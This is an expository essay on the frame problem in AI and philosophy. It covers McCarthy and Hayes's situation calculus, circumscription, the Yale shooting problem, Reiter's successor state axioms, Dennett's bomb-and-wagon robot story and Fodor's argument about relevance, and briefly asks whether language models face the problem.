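# The frame problem and relevance realization: how minds and AI systems decide what matters

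## What the frame problem is and how it bears on judgment

The frame problem is a difficulty in artificial intelligence that the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first described in 1969. Their question was a narrow one about how to write down in logic what an action changes without also writing down everything it leaves alone. Philosophers later used the name for a much broader question, which is how anyone who knows a great deal finds the few facts that matter to a decision without going through all the others. Computer scientists now have workable answers to the narrow question, but the broad one is still open and concerns people as much as machines.

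Even planning a dinner can raise the frame problem. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, imagine a host choosing a main course for Granny. The host settles on osso buco because Granny likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant that specializes in the dish, and has complained that she always gets kedgeree. The choice seems reasonable, but the host has known Granny for years and has far more evidence than this. Osso buco is veal shank, and the host didn't recall Granny once saying that you can't find good veal any more.

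Several thousand other dishes, the date and the colour of the curtains never came to mind either. The host consciously considered only one dish and three facts about Granny. Most of the decision lay in narrowing the possibilities to these, which the host did without noticing. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, which reports nine experiments with 3,972 US residents, treats this narrowing as a separate and understudied step before choosing. There are far too many possibilities to go through, yet a few good candidates come quickly to mind. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, ask instead how people manage to leave the right things out.

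### Three problems with one name

The **logical frame problem** is the one posed in 1969. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, illustrates it with a lamp. Suppose a system has one rule that pressing the switch changes whether the lamp is lit, and another that selling the lamp changes who owns it. People take it for granted that pressing the switch doesn't change the owner. A system that accepts only what it can deduce from its rules can't, so someone has to add a formula for it (a "frame axiom"), another for the fact that selling the lamp doesn't turn it off, and so on for every pairing of an action with a fact it doesn't change. The logical problem is how to get the same conclusions without the long list. It concerns only what to write down, so a short set of formulas could solve it even if a computer would take far too long to use them.

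The **computational frame problem** is the problem of updating a large stock of beliefs after a change without taking the time to check them all. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a robot that takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. The robot stores its knowledge as sentences that give the location of the cup, the room temperature, the date, the colour of the tea-pot and countless other details. Once the cup has moved, the sentence giving its location is wrong, but nearly all the others are still true. A robot with a small store could check every sentence, but one that knew about as much as a person would have to go through an enormous database every time it turned a motor.

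Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, named the usual remedy the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program changes the entries that the action obviously affects and leaves the rest unchanged. This takes little computation and works most of the time. But it fails if there was a spoon in the cup, because the spoon moved too and the robot's record still shows it in its old place.

How could the robot have known that the spoon was worth checking? This is an example of the **epistemological frame problem**, which is how a thinker who knows a lot can find what is relevant without examining everything that isn't. Telling the robot to consider only the relevant consequences of its action restates the problem, because relevance depends on the task. Suppose the robot moves a cup from a cupboard shelf to within reach of the teapot. The cup's new position matters if the robot is making tea, while the bare patch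 of shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard.

Facts also don't come labelled with what they will turn out to be relevant to. In an example from Chow's (2013) *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, tonight's football result seems unrelated to whether there is beer in a friend's fridge, but it is highly relevant if the friend's favourite team was playing and the friend drinks too much whenever they win. Fast lookup doesn't solve this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. The mystery is how a thinker would work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to the task.

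Chow further divides the epistemological problem into how a system limits the computation its search requires and how that search finds the right things. A system that considered five facts picked at random would need very little computation, but it would be useless. Many proposed solutions appeal to heuristics (quick rules of thumb), and Chow objects that they explain how a search can take so little computation but not why it succeeds as often as it does.

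Researchers disagree about how much success needs explaining. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that rational thinking draws on all the relevant evidence a person has available. Sperber and Wilson reply that nobody does this and nobody should want to, since it would take great effort and yield very few beliefs. They add that a problem which starts from such a standard may not be well posed. This seems right as a reply to Fodor, but it is weaker against Chow's version of the problem, which is only about how people do reasonably well. Chow even grants that some relevant facts are permanently out of reach: if the number of hairs on Caesar's head somehow affected next year's economy, no economist could use it. We still need to explain how Granny's host, who missed the remark about veal, came up with the Italian restaurant and the kedgeree.

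### How the name spread

McCarthy took the word "frame" from geometry. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), he explains that one early approach borrowed the idea of a co-ordinate frame. It attached the properties of objects to a frame, then declared that, within that frame, an action changes only the properties on its list. He adds that "persistence problem", which some people had begun to use, might have been a better name. Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis, in *The Two Frame Problems*, supposed that the word referred to the frames of a film strip. They also warned readers not to confuse it with Marvin Minsky's "frames", which are a way of organizing knowledge about kinds of things.

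AI researchers, as well as philosophers, used the term loosely. A year after McCarthy and Hayes, Raphael (1970), in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, described the problem as maintaining an appropriate "frame of reference" at each stage of solving a problem, which is much vaguer than a question about formulas. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues collected such definitions, including a 1979 one by Jon Doyle about updating beliefs efficiently. They concluded that the literature contained two different problems. In one, the conditions to check are clear but too numerous, and in the other, everyday concepts are too ragged for anyone to state the conditions at all. Their example of the second, taken from Hayes, is whether a cup will rise when someone lifts the saucer under it. That depends on whether the saucer tilts, whether someone has tied a string to the handle, whether the cup is metal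 and there is a magnet nearby, and so on without end.

Philosophers took up the problem in 1978, when Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can revise them as it acts to keep them roughly true. Fodor asked much the same about a robot in 1983. By 1987 he was calling the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and by then it had little to do with the effects of actions.

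Dennett's essay *Cognitive Wheels*, best known for its story of robots that fail to save a battery from a bomb, explicitly adopted the broader meaning of "frame problem". Dennett knew that McCarthy and Hayes meant something narrow, and that other people in AI used the term for all of planning in real time, which Hayes, in correspondence with him, had called "the whole pudding". With apologies to both men, Dennett used the broader meaning because a solution to the narrow problem might only move the difficulty elsewhere, and in that case he thought the name should move with it. He thought AI needed a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and works with a well-chosen portion.

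McCarthy was not persuaded. In McCarthy's *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), a short set of numbered comments, he finds the essay's definition of the frame problem unclear and proposes keeping the term for the narrow problem and inventing a more descriptive one for the generalization. He also agrees with McDermott that formalizing non-monotonic reasoning (reasoning in which a new fact can overturn an old conclusion) had essentially solved the narrow problem. For the wide one he liked McDermott's phrase "the prediction problem". (He agreed with most of the rest of the essay, apart from Dennett's putting mayonnaise in a turkey sandwich.)

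The term "prediction problem" doesn't describe what worried Dennett, though. He argues in the essay that a robot could know everything that would follow from each of its actions, with the correct probability for every effect, and still fail. It would have the one prediction that mattered, that the bomb will stay on the wagon, but would have to find it among many irrelevant ones, such as that the wheels will make noise or that no elephant will be present. More accurate predictions wouldn't make that search any easier.

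The dispute then grew more heated, and in 1987 Hayes wrote that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Lormand, surveying the dispute a decade later, agreed with the engineers that the philosophers' problems only superficially resembled the original problem. But he added that someone must still meet those challenges if human thought is to make sense as computation. Zenon Pylyshyn, whom Salay quotes in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, had predicted in 1987 that the problem of relevance would remain serious long after the technical problems with frame axioms were over.

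McCarthy's advice about names would have prevented a lot of confusion, but it came too late to change how people used the term. One author can write that the frame problem has a solution and another that it has none, and both can be correct, because the first means the logical problem and the second means the epistemological one. Cognitive scientists now use a separate term, *relevance realization*, for what a mind does when it copes with the wide problem. It is the continuing process by which an agent comes to treat some things as mattering and ignores the rest.

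### Relevance and good judgment

Wisdom is commonly described as a list of qualities that researchers can measure separately. **Calibration** is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. **Intellectual humility** means recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and acting accordingly, for instance by asking somebody who knows more. Many lists also include **metacognition**, which is monitoring and steering one's own thinking. **Good deliberation** means thinking a matter through before acting, weighing the reasons for and against each option fairly, and taking an amount of time that suits the stakes.

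Suppose Granny's host has all of these. The host is 80% sure that the meal will please her, and dinners this host is 80% sure of do go well four times in five. The host knows that other people know Granny better, and checks with Grandpa that she hasn't had veal this week, as Sperber and Wilson's host does. The host also takes some trouble to compare osso buco with two or three alternatives. The remark about bad veal can still stay out of mind throughout, because weighing the facts carefully won't bring in one the host hasn't thought of.

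The list therefore seems to omit something that its other items depend on. But the example can also support the opposite view. Checking with Grandpa was an act of humility, and he might well have mentioned what Granny now thinks of veal. Perhaps the familiar qualities, working together, are enough to find what is relevant, and "judging relevance" is only a name for their combined effect. So one question is whether judging relevance unites the parts of wisdom.

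The other question is whether language models already do it. A **language model** is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Developers train it to predict text, so that it can continue a passage plausibly, and then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They don't give it a separate sentence for every fact about tea-cups, or a frame axiom for each thing that moving a cup leaves unchanged. The logical frame problem, in its 1969 form, therefore does not obviously apply to it.

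Whether language models face the epistemological problem depends partly on how it is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a problem of capturing relevance in the sentence-like representations that early AI used, though it acknowledges arguments that the problem also arises for neural networks. Someone who considers the sentence-like format essential could argue that language models avoid the problem because they are built differently. But Chow's definition applies to any system that has a great deal of information and must consider mostly the relevant part, however the system stores it.

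Researchers have begun to test this directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) poses the frame problem to language models as a prompt in ordinary language. But whoever writes a prompt has already decided which facts to include, and Granny's host had no one to do that. Sorting relevant facts from irrelevant ones on a page may be a different ability from remembering an old remark about veal while planning dinner.

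## The frame problem in logic and its solution

The frame problem first came up in a proof about a phone call. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving in logic that a plan will reach its goal. One test case was a person who looks up a number in the phone book and dials it. The premises seemed to cover everything. The caller has a phone book and a telephone, and the other person is listed and at home. Looking up a listed number gives the caller the number, and dialling it starts a conversation with anyone at home.

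But the conclusion didn't follow, because the premises didn't rule out that looking up the number would make the telephone vanish or send the other person out. McCarthy and Hayes added a hypothesis that it did neither, which they admitted was "quite ad hoc".

### Actions as formulas

They used a notation called the **situation calculus**. A situation is the state of the whole world at one moment, and a **fluent** is a fact that can change from one situation to another, such as where the wagon is. Logicians now usually write do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, and S0 for the starting situation. Because do(a, s) is also a situation, these terms can nest. For example, do(dial, do(lookUp, S0)) is the situation after looking up the number and then dialling it. The computer scientist Ray Reiter later insisted, in the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about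 Actions and Change (1997), that a situation is a history of actions rather than the state of the world at one moment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difficulty with only two actions, painting and moving. In the notation above, their effects are:

- Colour(x, c, do(paint(x, c), s))
- Position(x, p, do(move(x, p), s))

The first formula means that an object has colour c after someone paints it that colour, and the second means that an object is at place p after someone moves it there.

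Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The moving formula implies that A ends up in the garden. The painting formula implies that A is blue just after the painting, but neither formula specifies how moving affects colour. A conclusion follows deductively only if it is true in every case the premises allow, and these premises allow a case in which moving A turns it green, so they don't imply that A is still blue.

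Two frame axioms fill this gap: an object keeps its colour when someone moves it, and it keeps its position when someone paints it. The number of axioms grows quickly, though, because most actions leave most facts unchanged. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, give using the phone and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada as examples of things that don't affect an object's colour. M actions and N fluents therefore need almost MN frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, that is about 100,000, and each further action can require nearly 1,000 more. Brachman and Levesque put the total at about twice MN, because they count separate axioms for a fact staying true and for it staying false.

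### Why classical logic can't state the law of inertia

People seem to rely instead on a single default, the **law of inertia**, by which a fact stays as it was unless something changes it. The "unless" is hard to capture in classical logic, which is **monotonic**, meaning that adding premises never takes a conclusion away. Suppose a general rule implies that A is still blue after the move, and then it turns out that the move dropped A into a pot of red paint. A person would give up the old conclusion. In classical logic the old conclusion stays, and adding that A is now red produces a contradiction. Someone could add an exception for pots of paint to the rule, but they would then need to add every other exception too, and nobody can list them all in advance.

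McCarthy and Hayes had already suggested adding an operator meaning "normally" to the logic, while warning that their ideas "may prove useless". A decade later came **circumscription**. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, describes it as a way to formalize jumping to a conclusion, namely that the things one can show to have some property are the only things that have it. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied the method to the frame problem by way of "abnormality". A single axiom takes the place of all the frame axioms (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "implies"):

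Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, do(a, s))

Here Ab(f, a, s) means that fact f is abnormal with respect to action a in situation s, or roughly that doing a in s makes f stop holding. So a fact that holds and isn't abnormal still holds after the action. The axiom alone doesn't establish that A stays blue when it is moved, because someone would still have to show that its being blue isn't abnormal with respect to moving. Circumscription addresses this by minimizing abnormality. It keeps only the models (ways of making the axioms true) whose set of abnormalities can't lose a member without making an axiom false.

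McCarthy tried this on a world of blocks that can be moved and painted, and hoped that in every minimal model a block would keep its colour when moved. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that a much simpler example showed he was wrong.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986) use a shooting as their example in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*. A man, whom later writers call Fred, is alive in S0. Loading a gun makes it loaded. Shooting Fred with a loaded gun kills him, so his being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot. McCarthy's axiom covers everything else. The question is whether Fred is dead after someone loads the gun, waits, and then shoots him.

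One can work through this in chronological order, assuming at each step that nothing is abnormal unless the axioms force it. Loading the gun doesn't affect Fred. Waiting affects nothing, so the gun is still loaded and Fred is still alive when the shot comes. The shot kills him, and his change from alive to dead is the only abnormality.

But one can also start from the end, by assuming that Fred's being alive is not abnormal with respect to the shot. Then the gun can't have been loaded at the time of the shot, because a loaded gun would have killed him. It was loaded just before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. The only abnormality is now the gun's being loaded, with respect to the wait, and Fred survives.

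| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Fred dead | Fred's being alive, at the shot |
| Unexpected outcome | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun unloaded, Fred alive | Fred alive | The gun's being loaded, during the wait |

No model has fewer abnormalities than these two, since Fred can't survive a shot from a loaded gun. Circumscription keeps both outcomes because neither one's set of abnormalities contains the other's. Counting abnormalities wouldn't decide between them either, as each has exactly one. A conclusion must be true in both outcomes, so all anyone can derive about Fred at the end is that he is either alive or dead.

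Nothing in the story unloads the gun, but under minimization an uncaused change is no worse than a caused one if it avoids a change elsewhere. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in two other non-monotonic logics, one of which McDermott had helped invent. They also found them when they used a different notation for time.

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the models in which abnormalities come as late as possible. This gives the right answer about Fred, because for him to survive, the gun would have had to come unloaded before the shot. It gives wrong answers elsewhere, as Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) note in *Reasoning about Action and Change*. If someone parks a car on Monday and finds it gone on Friday, for example, a preference for late changes would put the theft on Thursday night, although it could have happened on any night since Monday.

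Hanks and McDermott's more basic objection to repairs of this kind was that someone has to know which conclusions are right before choosing the preference that produces them, so "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion" and the logic is just a way of writing it down. Their objection seems fair. Preferring late changes was attractive in Fred's case because causes come before their effects, and the formulas about abnormality left causes out.

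Another way to rescue defaults took longer to catch on. The backward route to Fred's survival uses the shooting formula in reverse, from "he lived" to "the gun wasn't loaded", so a rule that can be used only from cause to effect blocks it. Reiter had proposed a "frame default" in 1980: if a fact held before, and it is consistent to assume that it still holds, conclude that it does. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott never tested this default and instead put McCarthy's abnormality into Reiter's logic. A program for the Space Shuttle later combined the frame default with one-way rules to check whether the craft could still manoeuvre in space when several parts of its control system had failed.

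### Reiter's successor state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that needs no defaults. It built on work by others, including Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990). The solution lists what can change each fluent, rather than what each action leaves unchanged.

Lespérance (2024), in *Reasoning about Actions in the Situation Calculus*, sets out the method in three steps. Take a fluent F and gather all its effect formulas into two conditions: γ⁺(a, s), under which action a makes F true, and γ⁻(a, s), under which a makes F false. (The two must never hold together.) Next, assume that these conditions are complete, so that F never changes unless one of them holds. Logicians call this assumption "explanation closure", since it means that every change has an explanation on the list. The last step combines everything into one **successor state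 axiom**, where ↔ means "if and only if" and ∨ means "or":

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

A fluent holds after an action if and only if either the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false.

In Fred's case, loading makes the gun loaded and none of the three actions unloads it, so the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading or the gun was already loaded. The gun is therefore still loaded after the wait, and the shot kills Fred.

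A wagon carrying a battery and a bomb, as in Dennett's story about robots, takes a little more work. Let On(x, s) mean that x is on the wagon in situation s, and In(x, s) that x is in the room. A robot can put something on the wagon, take it off, pull the wagon out of the room or push it back in. Write Rides(x, s) as shorthand for "x is the wagon itself or is on it". Then two axioms are enough:

On(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = putOn(x) ∨ (On(x, s) ∧ a ≠ takeOff(x))

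In(x, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = pushIn ∧ Rides(x, s)) ∨ (In(x, s) ∧ ¬(a = pullOut ∧ Rides(x, s)))

At the start, the wagon is in the room with the battery and the bomb on it, and a table is in the corner. The robot pulls the wagon out. Pulling neither puts anything on the wagon nor takes anything off, so by the axiom for On, the battery and the bomb are still on it. Both were in the room, but they were riding on a wagon that the robot pulled out, so by the axiom for In, they have left the room. The table wasn't riding on anything and is still in its corner.

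None of this used a frame axiom. The variable a stands for any action, so if somebody later gives the robot the ability to paint, these two axioms already imply that painting doesn't move the bomb.

With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, there are now 1,000 successor state axioms. Each action also needs a precondition axiom, which states when the action is possible, bringing the total to 1,100 instead of about 100,000. The system also needs formulas stating that differently named actions are different, or it couldn't rule out that pulling the wagon is a way of taking the bomb off it. Stating this for every pair of actions adds 4,950 very short formulas. Brachman and Levesque note that an axiom's length depends on how many actions affect its fluent, and they assume that relatively few do, which keeps the axioms short. They also note that the method requires actions with definite outcomes, so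 it would have to be extended to handle tossing a coin.

But a short description doesn't guarantee quick reasoning. A program can find out whether the bomb is in the room after fifty actions by working backward. The axiom for In turns a question about the last situation into one about the situation before it, and so on back to S0. The program has to do this fifty times even if the robot never went near the bomb. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, therefore separates the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from the inferential frame problem, which remains. STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, avoids much of the work with a version of the sleeping dog strategy, in which each action comes with lists of facts to add and delete. But Lespérance points out that this works only if the system starts with complete knowledge of the initial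 state.

### Indirect effects and unlisted obstacles

Suppose the battery has a label stuck to it. The label is on the battery and not on the wagon, so the axiom for In wrongly implies that the label stays in the room when the wagon leaves. The **ramification problem** is how to derive indirect effects, such as the label moving with the battery, without listing them for every action. A general law that anything attached to an object moves with it would contradict the axiom, because the law implies that the label left the room and the axiom implies that it stayed.

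Minimizing change doesn't always identify the right outcome either. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a room whose light is on exactly when its two switches are both up or both down. One switch is up, the other is down and the light is off. Someone flips the raised switch down. The other switch should stay down and the light should come on. But the rule linking the switches to the light would also be satisfied if the other switch moved up by itself and the light stayed off. Each outcome involves two changes, and neither set of changes contains the other, as with Fred and the gun.

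Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a solution that classes the switches as basic fluents, which actions change directly, and the light as a derived one. The program updates the switches first and then works out the light from them. This requires someone to know that the switches control the light and not the other way round. According to Lifschitz, the Space Shuttle program also used the frame default because of indirect effects. Flipping a switch in the Shuttle had consequences throughout a complicated device, and extending explanation closure to cover them isn't straightforward.

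The **qualification problem** is the difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to work. McCarthy and Hayes encountered it in their example of a phone call. The page with the number may be missing, someone may have inked the number out, the caller may be blind, or the phone system may be out of order. They could extend the list indefinitely, so it was "impractical to exclude each difficulty separately". Similarly, a precondition axiom for pulling out the robot's wagon might require the robot to be at the handle and the door to be open, but a wheel might have jammed, or somebody might have chained the wagon to a radiator.

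Circumscription began as a proposal for this problem. A program would assume that the only obstacles are those it can derive from what it knows, and act on that assumption. McCarthy explicitly called such conclusions conjectures that the starting facts include "all the relevant facts". So circumscription can use this assumption, but it can't find a relevant fact that nobody supplied.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues argue that the qualification problem arises when someone decides what to include in the description of the world, not later, when they represent actions. In their example, flipping a switch turns on a bulb unless a war has destroyed the power line. A description with no fluent for the war can't include this exception.

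### What someone has to choose first

To write 1,000 successor state axioms, somebody also has to know which of the 100 actions can change each fluent. Reiter's method saves this person from writing down the 100,000 or so cases in which an action leaves a fluent unchanged, but it assumes that the axioms list every case in which an action does change one.

Suppose someone writing the axiom for In forgot that things on a wagon move with it, and wrote that pulling the wagon out removes only the wagon. It would then follow that the bomb is still in the room. Forgetting an effect in a successor state axiom thus makes a false conclusion provable, whereas forgetting a frame axiom only left a question open when frame axioms were separate formulas.

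Whoever writes the axioms must also correct the mistake. Successor state axioms belong to classical logic, where adding an exception doesn't withdraw an earlier conclusion. Lespérance notes that adding new actions or effects means working out the axioms again. If moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, someone has to notice this and rewrite the axiom for colour. Non-monotonic logics were meant to let a program revise its own conclusions in such cases.

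The choice of fluents matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example of Fodor's, in which any particle counts as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. One short formula can express this change, but it undermines the observation behind the law of inertia, that most actions leave most facts unchanged. The observation is true of colours and positions, but false if the list of facts includes enough things like fridgeons, which logic alone gives no reason to leave out.

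In the wagon example, someone made this choice before writing the axioms, deciding that whether a thing is on the wagon needed a fluent and that the noise of the wheels didn't. The choice was easy because the story had only one room and four actions and already included the bomb. Reiter's axioms would not help a robot that had to make such choices for itself in a room nobody had described to it.

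## Dennett, Fodor and Dreyfus on the wider problem of relevance

The wagon, the battery and the bomb come from the story that opens Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels*, in which three robots try in turn to save the battery. The designers build each new robot to correct the fault in the last one, but each fails in a new way.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key, and works out that pulling out the wagon the battery is on will bring the battery out too. R1 gets the battery out, but the bomb is on the same wagon. R1 had a record of where the bomb was but never derived that pulling the wagon would also move the bomb. Dennett traces the mistake to a policy of early planning programs, which assumed that an action changes only what its description lists as changing. A program with this policy could plan to carry a plate of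 turkey to the table and predict that the turkey would stay in the kitchen.

The designers therefore build R1D1 to deduce the side effects of its plans as well. It comes up with the same plan and starts working through the consequences. It has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and has begun to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels, when the bomb goes off. Reiter's successor state axioms would not have prevented this. They let a robot derive that the bomb leaves with the wagon, but they also let it derive any number of other truths, and they don't mark the one about the bomb as urgent.

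The last robot, R2D1, has a method for labelling each implication as relevant or irrelevant to its project. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers yell at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications, each of which it puts on a list of things to ignore. The labels save no time, because R2D1 must derive and consider each implication before labelling it. Dennett quotes Minsky's argument that more axioms wouldn't help, because axioms can only permit conclusions, never forbid them. A system with axioms about relevance would still produce all the unwanted conclusions, along with new ones stating that they are irrelevant.

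If a designer gave R2D1 a deadline, it would act on whatever it had labelled by then, which might be mostly facts about walls and wheels. It needs a way to leave out irrelevant facts without considering them first.

### The midnight snack

People leave things out in this way all the time. Dennett describes getting himself a midnight snack. He thinks there is leftover turkey, mayonnaise and a bottle of beer in the fridge, so he decides to make a sandwich. The plan takes him a moment and it works, but it depends on a lot of knowledge he never thinks about. Friction will keep the turkey between the slices of bread while he carries the plate to his chair. Once the beer is in the glass, it is no longer in the bottle. A hand that is holding the mayonnaise jar can't also spread the mayonnaise, and the mayonnaise won't dissolve the knife.

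Dennett never thought about these facts, but he argues that he used them, because he would have changed his plan if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the knife too fragile for spreading. A *Sphex* wasp, by contrast, repeats its routine of checking its burrow until it collapses. Behaviour that can adjust to so many facts must somehow draw on information about them, quickly and mostly unconsciously. A modest goal for a snack-making robot, then, is to be surprised by concrete mayonnaise or a beer glass glued to the shelf, since surprise requires having expected something else.

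Dennett thinks generations of philosophers missed this problem because they took the meanings of thoughts as given. He illustrates this with a story in the style of David Hume, who explained learning by the association of ideas. A child is spanked whenever she reaches for the cookie jar, so the idea of reaching comes to call up the idea of pain, and she stops. Given what pain means, it would be absurd for the idea to make her spin on one foot or recite poetry instead. But something in her head must actually have the effects that suit that meaning, and the story doesn't explain how. Dennett compares this to explaining how a magician saws a lady in half by saying that he only appears to do it. AI researchers couldn't leave this unexplained, because a computer starts with no information about the world, and they have to find a way to give it every banal fact about jars and hands.

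McDermott replied to the philosophers that people miss consequences too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, novice chess players often fail to foresee what a move will lead to, although they have all the information they need. Dennett had already granted this, observing that people plan every step of getting a piano upstairs and then have to turn back because of an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. If they seldom paint themselves into corners, he suggests, it may be because they remember stories about fools who did, and because they check their progress often.

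This lowers the standard a robot has to meet. With frequent checks, R1 could have noticed the bomb on its way out of the door. But a robot has to know what to check for, and someone who has heard the story about the fool with a paintbrush still has to remember it before reaching the corner.

### Cognitive wheels

Dennett uses the term **cognitive wheel** for any proposal about how thinking works that is "profoundly unbiological", however elegant it is as technology. An engineer might one day build a robot that makes snacks reliably and still learn nothing about how people make them. Real wheels are excellent for getting around, but no mammal, bird or reptile has them. One likely reason is that a living wheel would need blood vessels, or something like them, to cross the joint where it turns on its axle.

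Dennett suspected that every existing proposal for dealing with the frame problem was a cognitive wheel. Even if a robot using a perfected version of McCarthy's circumscription got around well in the real world, the detailed steps by which it minimized abnormalities would probably correspond to nothing in a human brain. As psychology, the proposal would then amount to saying that people jump to conclusions and ignore things, which everyone already knew. Dennett allows that McCarthy could defend the logic as a way to clarify what any solution has to achieve, in a brain or a machine. He also notes that every computer model of the mind contains cognitive wheels at some level of detail. He therefore uses the term to warn psychologists, not to object to robots that work.

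### Fodor's argument

Dennett had no solution but saw nothing in the problem that ruled one out. Fodor was more pessimistic and argued that the kind of computation cognitive scientists understood could not explain how people decide what to believe.

His argument starts from a contrast with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, and they go on looking unequal to someone who has measured them. The visual system has no access to what the person now believes about the lines. Fodor called such a system "informationally encapsulated". It has so little information to work with that finding the relevant part is hardly a problem. But what he called central thinking, which settles what a person believes, can draw on everything the person knows. Drawing on Chow and on Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*,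 one can set out the rest of the argument in steps:

1. Settling what to believe is **isotropic**, which means that any piece of knowledge could turn out to be relevant to any question. Fodor's model was science, in which "our botany constrains our astronomy".
2. It is also **holistic**. How well supported a belief is depends on the whole system of beliefs, for instance on how simple that system would be with the new belief in it.
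3. A computation responds only to local properties of the symbols it works on, meaning their form.
4. Relevance and simplicity are not local properties. They depend on how a belief relates to the others.
5. The only way for a computation to be sure of getting them right is to go through the whole system of beliefs, which would take far too long.
6. Yet people settle what to believe quickly and fairly well, so they can't be doing it by computation of this kind.

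The third and fourth steps are the hardest to picture. A program can easily check whether a stored sentence contains the word "veal", because that depends only on the sentence's form. But the form doesn't show whether the sentence matters for Granny's dinner. That depends on what osso buco is made of, whether she still thinks what she thought last year, and perhaps who else is coming.

Since Fodor also believed that computation was the only plausible theory of how a mind could work, he concluded that cognitive science was unlikely to explain the most flexible kinds of thinking. He stated this as a mock law, "Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science": the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

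"Hamlet's problem" is the same difficulty from an engineer's point of view. A robot working out the consequences of an action can never be completely sure that it hasn't overlooked something important, so it is hard to say when it should stop thinking. R1 stopped too soon, and the other two robots were still thinking when the bomb went off.

### Sleeping dogs and fridgeons

McDermott's sleeping dog strategy gives the robot a stopping point, although it sometimes fails, as it did with the spoon in the tea-cup. Fodor objected that the strategy is empty until someone has decided what counts as a fact.

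Fodor meant his example of "fridgeons" to show this. Every particle in the universe is a fridgeon for as long as his fridge is on. Suppose a robot kept a separate record for each particle and followed the "sleeping dog" strategy, which leaves records unchanged unless there is a reason to update them. When someone switched the fridge off, the robot would be wrong about nearly all the particles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's about induction. Before a certain date, a thing is "grue" if it is green, and after that date it is "grue" if it is blue. Every green emerald examined before the date is also grue, so the same observations seem to support both the prediction that emeralds will still be green afterwards and the prediction that they will be blue. The puzzle shows that induction works only with the right predicates, and fridgeons show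 that the same is true of the law of inertia.

Programmers avoid the difficulty by leaving fridgeons out. In a passage that Chow quotes, Fodor complains that they make such decisions case by case, without a principle. He seems to be right, but a robot or a person may not need one. Nobody keeps track of fridgeons in daily life. Chow suggests that human representations reflect how the world is organized, insofar as they track things in it. For a creature with such representations, inertia is a fairly safe assumption. Fodor's example then leaves the question of where good predicates come from, which is as much about learning and evolution as about logic.

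### Does anyone reason as Fodor describes?

Fodor's fifth step is about how a computation could be *sure* of judging relevance correctly. The philosopher Richard Samuels replied that "guarantees are beside the point", because people don't have them either. As Chow reports, Samuels thought people might well fail in exactly the cases where a computational theory predicts failure, those where judging relevance well would require consulting too many of their beliefs.

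Dietrich and Fields go further and argue that nothing physical could be fully isotropic. Their main premise is that people often discover only afterwards what was relevant. When biologists rediscovered Mendel's work on heredity in the early twentieth century, they took it for a rival to Darwin's theory, and it became obvious only later that the two belonged together. To be certain of leaving out nothing relevant, a thinker would have to consider all the evidence in the universe for every hypothesis. A thinker who leaves anything out may miss something relevant, and is then encapsulated.

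They also doubt that a mind could check its beliefs one by one, because they think the mind generates beliefs on demand instead of storing them. Most people believe that it is dark inside their liver and that there are no horses on the moon, but few have those sentences stored in memory.

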